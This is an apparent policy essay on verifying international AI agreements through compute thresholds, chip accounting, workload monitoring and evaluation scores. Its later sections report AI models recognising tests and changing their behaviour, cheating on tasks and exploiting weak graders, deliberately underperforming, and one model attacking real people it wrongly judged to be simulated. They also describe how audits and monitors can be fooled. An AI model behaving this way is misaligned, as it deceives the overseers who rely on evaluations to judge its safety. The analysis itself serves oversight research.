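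None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* examines counts inference, the computing done when a model is used. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute is the same.

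*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure:

*score = a × log (training compute) + b × log (inference compute)*

With equal weights *a* and *b*, a tenfold increase in inference would make up for a tenfold cut in training. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It would also be much less convenient for a regulator than training compute, because users can change how long a model reasons once it is released, and nobody knows the right weights in advance.

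### A first filter or a poor proxy

Heim and Koessler propose training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Tests of a model's capabilities would then help determine what safeguards it needs. A first filter has to be easy to measure and available early. Estimates of risk would be a better guide, but they are much harder to produce, and capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. A compute threshold also spares most universities and small companies, because they cannot afford a training run that large. The Institute for Law & AI's article also treats compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and calls for a way to update the threshold.

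Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast. She called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant problems but misjudged the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed the laws that use them.

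Their reply works well for models that cross the threshold without being dangerous. That mistake leads to some unnecessary testing, and in the EU the developer can contest the classification. The reply works less well for a dangerous model below the threshold, which may never be examined further. Algorithmic progress, distillation and inference all produce mistakes of this second kind, and raising the threshold to reduce paperwork would produce more. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but it first has to find out about them.

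Later work agrees more with Hooker about the facts but still supports using compute as a filter. Erben and colleagues report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They no longer recommend using a threshold to track a particular level of capability over time, and instead suggest using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes efficiency gains as the most widely discussed structural threat to the whole approach, and lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as others.

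Neither side has shown how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss, and knowing that would settle much of the argument. For now, a threshold seems defensible as one way to choose which models to examine, but much less defensible as the only limit in a treaty that treats every model below it as safe.

### Fixed weights for chemicals and a moving one for compute

The Montreal Protocol counts a tonne of CFC-11 the same regardless of who makes it or when. If the harm from each tonne tripled every year, as the capability from each FLOP may have done, a country producing a capped 1,000 tonnes a year would, after three years, be doing as much damage as 27,000 tonnes did at the start.

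The weight for compute also differs between developers. Two companies that each use 10²⁵ FLOP in the same month may get very different models, depending on their data and methods, which they keep secret. Chemists in rival countries can repeat each other's measurements of CFC-11, but an American laboratory has no reason to tell a Chinese one how efficiently it trains. A joint experiment on training efficiency could also be out of date within a year, whereas joint measurements of nuclear tests stayed useful because the rock under the test site in Kazakhstan did not change.

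MIRI's example treaty tries to stop developers from getting more capability out of the same amount of compute by restricting research on better algorithms. Inspectors would check that training runs above 10²² FLOP used only methods that existed before the agreement. If this worked, compute would become a much more stable guide to capability. But inspectors would have to detect banned methods as well as excess compute, and a new training method can fit in a short file.

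The alternative is to revise the threshold often. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that Heim and Koessler suggest this might be necessary every couple of months, while a treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil calls for at least one meeting a year. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, yet it has found even a first revision difficult. In a treaty, every revision would also give rival governments another chance to argue over whose models the treaty should cover.

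## Counting chips and how they are used

A threshold on training compute is useful only if someone can find the chips that do the training. Chips are physical objects, like cylinders of uranium and unlike the figures in a developer's report. An agreement about chips could control how many exist and where they are, how much computing they do, or what the computing is for.

An inspector could count the 10,000 chips in a data hall within a few days. Finding out how much they computed last month would require measurements covering the whole month. To learn whether the chips were used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, the inspector would have to see some of the work, which the owner has good reasons to keep secret.

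### Estimating the stock from sales

TSMC, which has most of its factories in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia designed about half of them.

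Designers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI, a research group, often estimates them from revenue. If a company earned $60 billion from a chip that sells for $30,000, it sold about 2 million of them. The estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* are rough, with most 90 per cent ranges spanning a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* checks them by comparing the silicon and memory that the estimated chips would have needed with what suppliers could provide. In the lake example, purchase records for the raw material provided the same kind of check, but only if the factory had a single supplier. TSMC is close to being a single supplier, but Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for about 6 per cent of chips in 2025.

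Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents* by comparing their peak speeds with that of Nvidia's H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google-designed chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). The conversion puts different chips on a common scale, as ozone depleting potential does for chemicals, but it is less settled. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold when measured by peak speed and 4.6-fold when measured by the chips' ability to run AI agents.

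Customs records show roughly where the chips went. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

### Large data centres and small ones

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November:

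| Data centre | Power capacity for computing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts |

Researchers find data centers through news reports, building permits and company announcements, then study satellite images of them. If they know which chips a site holds, they multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs. Otherwise they estimate power from the cooling equipment they can see. About four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle would mean between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The estimates are for the power a site can draw rather than the power it actually uses.

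Researchers have much more trouble finding sites smaller than 100 megawatts, and they know less about China. They have estimated that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available Chinese totals as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque.

How much a missing site matters depends on what an agreement prohibits. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A developer would therefore need this many:

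| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York | 32,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold | 3,250 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban in MIRI's example treaty | 325 |

These numbers are the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantities. If each chip and its share of the server need 1.5 kilowatts, 32,500 chips draw about 50 megawatts, half the size at which Epoch AI generally begins to track a site. The 325 chips would fit in one room. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

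### Smuggled chips and the material balance

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing capacity. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even 290,000 would be enough for almost nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

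Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips have been smuggled into China. Indictments and press investigations into chips leaving legal channels suggest about 530,000, and evidence about dealers inside China suggests about 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because each estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three. The largest unknown is how much of the trade investigators have discovered. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000. If all of them are true, the total would be about 375,000 if investigators have found 80 per cent of the trade, and about 3 million if they have found 10 per cent.

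The IAEA's material balance accounting, which compares the stock expected from records with the stock found, also works for chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed had disposed of none, about 50,000 were unaccounted for. They might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none reached China.

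Chips ought to suit this kind of accounting better than plutonium does, because they can be counted one by one. An honest owner's records should therefore match the count exactly, as they do at most reactors. The method should work well in a single hall with cameras on the doors.

Chip accounting fails for the world as a whole because nobody knows how many chips there were at the start. Companies had sold about 20 million before anyone began a register. Smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity, so a 10 per cent error in the total would be more than large enough to hide them. It is also uncertain how many chips have gone out of use, because they wear out and owners scrap them, and an inspector would have to see the scrap to confirm it. Once a chip has left a building, a swipe sample can't show that it was there.

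Even a perfect register of chips would not show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train on. American rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) still recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Many small sites can train one model together, so a search for large buildings could miss them all. Chips are easier to track because their supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

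A later system might estimate a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away than it is. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could reply from somewhere else.

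### Accounting for chip-hours

The number of chips sets only an upper limit on how much computing they do. Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which the owner keeps a register of every job. Inspectors verify as many entries as they can, then check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, of which inspectors verify 6.9 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the other 300,000 could perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, less than half of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. After three months at this rate, the unverified hours would allow about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which exceeds the limit. Large plutonium plants pose a similar problem, because even a small percentage of a very large flow is enough to matter.

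Inspectors could verify an entry by rerunning part of the job on other computers and comparing the results. Both sides would have to trust those computers not to leak the owner's code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues separate correctness from completeness, as the IAEA does, and want inspectors to look for undeclared computing both in known data centres and in hidden ones. They propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

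| Layer | What it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that rivals may not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | A comparison of the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | A check that declared jobs add up to the total | Needs trusted computers to analyse the results |
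| Whistleblowers | Reports of any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence about hidden sites and much else | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so verification could still work if one layer failed. They consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would exclude the 325 chips in the table above. Sensors also have to be attached to hardware, so those in known data centres still depend on a good count of the chips.

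Scher and Thiergart suggest a way for inspectors to rule out large training runs while learning less about the work the chips do. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a question in text requires very little data to leave the group of chips that produces the answer. If inspectors limited the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, each group could serve customers but could hardly take part in a large training run. Inspectors would then need to check cables and switches rather than code.

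In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that a chip drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. A statistical model fitted only to data from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This is promising for one chip, but 10,000 separate monitors with the same false alarm rate would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to combine the monitors' results.

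More seriously, the monitor depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Scher and Thiergart had expected this kind of measurement to be difficult to use against a determined state unless inspectors could see the code for a while and label the examples correctly. The test ban dispute centered on a similar need for calibration that both sides had accepted.

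### What inspectors could do now

Published opinions about readiness seem to conflict. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that the amount and allocation of computing can be verified today or in the near future. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors with access to staff and hardware could already make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. But Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. In December 2026, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still considered the technical tools unready in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*.

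Much of the difference comes from what each writer wants to verify and how much access they assume. Inspectors could already confirm that a known data centre is switched off or count its chips. With enough access, they could probably detect a large training run at a company that was not trying hard to hide it. But they have no tested way for a data centre to keep serving its customers while proving to a hostile government that it is doing nothing else. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether it is verifiable, and argue that investing in verification now could widen the choices available later.

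### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Two November 2026 proposals from the AI Futures Project directly address how computing is used. The group wants leading AI companies to slow the development of more capable models. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the computing they can see matches the report and that the company has no other computing.

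Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how this would work:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used and details such as who started it, which model it ran, and which code and data it used.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
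4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Their example compares a company before and after it moves computing away from capability research:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Customers' other use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
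| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent on capability work from January 2027 would delay by a year the point when AI systems begin to improve AI very rapidly. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

A slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport, and Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method is not robust enough for that. Their main concerns include computing that the company uses elsewhere and capability work that it files under another heading, both of which can happen without any intent to deceive. They estimate that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under strong pressure.

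That figure is a forecast for a proposed system. An error equal to 6 per cent of a company's total computing would still be large relative to a cap of 15 per cent, since a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, the error would amount to 60,000 H100s, nearly twice the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Even so, that accuracy would be a great improvement on the present, when outsiders have to guess.

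A limit on the share of computing used for capability research also lets the amount grow as the company adds chips. Suppose this company cuts capability research from 64 to 20 per cent of its computing, but its stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, as world capacity did in Li's figures. Capability research would use the equivalent of 640,000 H100s before the cut and 1.35 million two years after it.

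Some researchers would prefer a different limit, such as a deployment lag, which would let a company use only models that are at least some months old for its own AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on computing to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland argues that a lag needs the same disclosures as a cap, because a company could otherwise run newer models on computing that auditors do not see.

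### Who decides what counts as capability work

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Training a better model clearly counts, as do experiments to improve algorithms. But they acknowledge that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, might reduce accidents and also make the model better at writing software.

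Under the broad definition, a company cannot exclude a project just because it has some safety benefit. However, useful safety research then has to compete with everything else for space under the cap. A narrower definition would avoid this but would give companies more room to label projects too generously as safety research.

The company makes the first classification itself, using both AI and staff. German banks' estimates of default risk were about a quarter lower where those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. If an AI company understated its capability work by the same proportion, a reported share of 15 per cent would mean a true share of 20 per cent.

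As a safeguard, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as other research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of that computing were really capability work, the sample would include some of it about 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. Someone would then have to recognise the misclassified project from a description the company wrote. This is harder than checking a mislabelled drum, which can be opened, because the description may not show what the research is for.

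Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports. This would encourage directors to check the numbers before signing them. It would deter deliberate lies much better than it would correct optimistic judgments about edge cases.

### The secrecy cost of access

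An auditor testing a classification may need to see code, data and conversations with models, all of which competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would also like to see. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, and the proposed logs leave those out. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

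Rival governments face the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control, where access that reveals cheating may also reveal weaknesses. A data centre might run military work beside commercial work. The technical layers try to avoid exposing the military work by having a device inspect the data and release only a verdict, but both governments would have to trust the device.

The volume of records is also a problem. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a single incident involving OpenAI's models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR had AI read them, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and was unsure how far to trust what the AI reported. METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limits on how much text it could process. An auditor of all a company's computing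 would face far more material and might depend on the company in the same way.

### Measurability, manipulability and consensus for chips and their use

| Quantity | Measurability | Manipulability | Scientific consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Very good on site, rough from sales records, poor for small hidden sites | Hard in a hall under inspection, easier for chips that never enter the register | Strong on how to count them, weaker on how to add up different kinds |
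| Amount of computing | Potentially good with meters and logs on site, poor from outside | Harder where independent sensors check the logs, easier where inspectors rely on the owner's records | Strong on the arithmetic, weaker on which unit suits which task |
| Purpose of computing | Poor without access to code and staff | Easy, because the company draws the line first | Weak, since there is no crisp definition |

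The order reverses when the quantities are ranked by how closely they track the danger. A chip in a warehouse harms nobody, and the same chip can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. A limit on only the number of chips would be the easiest to verify, but it would restrict much harmless work. Limits on the purpose of the computing would target the danger much more precisely, but the parties would have to agree on thousands of judgments about research that one of them wants to keep secret.

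Even without a treaty, auditors from rival companies or countries could test how far experts would disagree about those judgments by classifying the same set of hypothetical computing jobs. Banks do something similar when they value the same hypothetical portfolio for their regulators. If the auditors' totals differed by ten percentage points, a cap of 15 per cent would mean little, even if nobody had falsified the logs.

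## Evaluation scores

A compute threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look. Evaluators then usually give the model a fixed set of tasks and calculate an *evaluation score*, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Some tests measure a capability, such as finding security flaws in software, and others measure a tendency, such as how often a model cheats when it has the chance. No treaty limits either kind of score, but the EU requires developers to test their largest models, and some developers have promised extra safeguards once a model can do certain things.

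Evaluation scores track danger more closely than FLOP or chip counts do. A model that cannot find security flaws will not hack a bank, however much compute was used to train it. But a score describes how a model performed under particular conditions, which the developer often chooses.

### What a score depends on besides the model

METR, the evaluator that investigated the incident with OpenAI's agents, publishes one of the most widely quoted scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks and records their times. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

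*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)*

METR also estimates the slope from the results. If the slope is 1, a model with a 12-hour time horizon completes 75 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 36-hour tasks.

The result depends on the choice of tasks and on the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. METR first tries several versions of that software on a small practice set, because a poor choice can make a capable model look weak.

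The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average score was about 50 per cent. A tester who counted a task as solved when any of the six attempts worked would report about 67 per cent.

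The other large choice is how to grade the work. Reviewers at METR check suspicious runs for cheating and re-score them. METR has also found that measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

These choices can change a published figure substantially. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR (2026) left out the roughly 15 per cent of its tasks that are public, the figure fell by 40 per cent, to roughly 7 hours. The model's high scores on the public tasks seemed legitimate, and most other models' time horizons hardly changed when those tasks were left out. METR also estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

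### Leaked questions, selected results and tuning

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes published tests and their answers, so they may inflate a model's test scores by accident. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions. The leading models showed little or no drop.

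Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each one's rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-rated one would on average score about 20 points above its true level. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it can happen even if every published vote is genuine. The organisation that runs the site disputed parts of the analysis.

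Tuning a model to a test changes the model but may not improve the ability the test is meant to measure. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a small model's training, its win rate on a test that imitates the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. A version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for conversation and submitted to the Arena ranked second. The public version later ranked about 30 places lower.

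All these distortions raise scores, because developers have mostly used scores to advertise. Under a treaty that capped dangerous capabilities, developers would instead prefer low scores. The existing evidence shows that developers respond to whatever a score is used for. There is much less evidence about how well tests would resist efforts to lower scores, and a developer needs no special skill to make a model perform below its best.

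### Tests that become too easy

A mass spectrometer can measure uranium enriched to 5 per cent or 90 per cent equally well. A capability test works only over a limited range, because it cannot separate two models that both solve nearly everything. The formula for the time horizon, again with a slope of 1, shows the problem:

| Task length | Success with a 12-hour time horizon | Success with a 24-hour time horizon |
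|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 96% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 75% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 33% |

On a test of twenty 8-hour tasks, the weaker model should complete about 12 and the stronger about 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. More and longer tasks would help, but timing a single 48-hour task may require paying an expert for more than a week of work.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities, which is the figure that matters for a rule that caps a capability.

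METR has since added tasks that take people far longer. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Arithmetic problems written as long stories, for example, partly test reading. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Many tests lacked a clear, agreed definition of the ability they were meant to measure, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

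Most tests also favour work that a computer can check. For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A long time horizon for programming is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can choose a good research question, although both abilities matter for automating AI research.

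### Models that recognise a test

Unlike uranium, whose enrichment does not change when an inspector arrives, a language model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently. This *evaluation awareness* is now common. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

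Anthropic looked for a stronger effect in its own audit of Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge then scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how those choices changed. The model might have behaved better, worse or only trivially differently.

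The figure of 96 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model classifies real jobs as likely tests. Suppose it gets equal numbers of tests and real jobs. If it classifies 90 per cent of real jobs as likely tests, only 52 per cent of the tasks it classifies this way are tests, and acting on the classification would affect real jobs almost as often as tests. If the rate for real jobs is only 5 per cent, 95 per cent of the tasks it classifies this way are tests, and it could behave well almost exclusively in tests.

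A small experiment suggests that the effect on behaviour can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark:

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
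| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a rule allowed cheating in at most 10 per cent of runs, one sentence would determine whether Fable 5.2 passed. The figures in the first column may be too low, since the model could have suspected a test without the hint. However, peralice chose a task and a sentence that were likely to show an effect, and calls the results very tentative.

On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary public programming task with a flawed grader. peralice concluded that the two models probably exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 had mainly got better at avoiding recognisable traps.

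A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In a security test that went wrong in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed the situation was not real. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only in tests would produce the same result.

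Researchers have also found that models can deliberately underperform on capability tests. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5, partly because an AI review of the model's written reasoning found no sign of it (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering wheel position to detect an official test, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

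The researchers measured the same gas on the road as in the laboratory, and did not need the company's permission. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how a model behaves in real use. This is harder because a diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, while a model may do something dangerous only rarely. If it does so once in 100,000 conversations, someone would have to examine about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a case, and would also have to recognise it. Customers may not want anyone to read their conversations. Outsiders can use released models, as the researchers could drive a Jetta, but developers' most capable models may be available only to their own staff.

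Responsibility is also less clear for AI models. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected tests, so the company had plainly broken the rules. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because it gets better at understanding its situation. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may point out that it might be in a test, but should behave consistently whether or not it is. A regulator could reasonably demand evidence of that consistency, such as results from matched tasks that differ only in how artificial they look.

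### Secret questions and the grading of real work

Testers can address some of these problems. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, so developers cannot easily train on them. Whoever operates the computers a model runs on can see every question, so when METR tests a model with public parameters, it uses a computing provider that does not store the data.

A time horizon also has a unit that people outside AI can understand, unlike a score of 87 per cent on a particular test. That makes implausible figures easier to spot, and other groups could in principle time their own experts on their own tasks. But the hours measure how long self-contained problems take people who are new to a project. METR warns that a model with an 8-hour time horizon cannot do everything an experienced employee does in a day.

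Grading real work would bring a test even closer to what people care about. An organisation could give models tasks from its own research and grade the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, much as METR's staff judged the tests that models had designed. This could reveal weaknesses that automatic grading misses. The drawback for a treaty is that the grades would depend on the graders' judgment, which a rival government would not have to accept.

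### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside testers rarely rely on their own measurements alone. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Most of the evidence was therefore Anthropic's declaration, which METR could check in a few places.

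METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held around fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

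The main public measure is an index that combines many test scores:

*acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025*

METR's estimate is 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

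Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with access only to the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

The private documents also differed from the public ones. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement accurately described the central estimate, but readers could not tell how close it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"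 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

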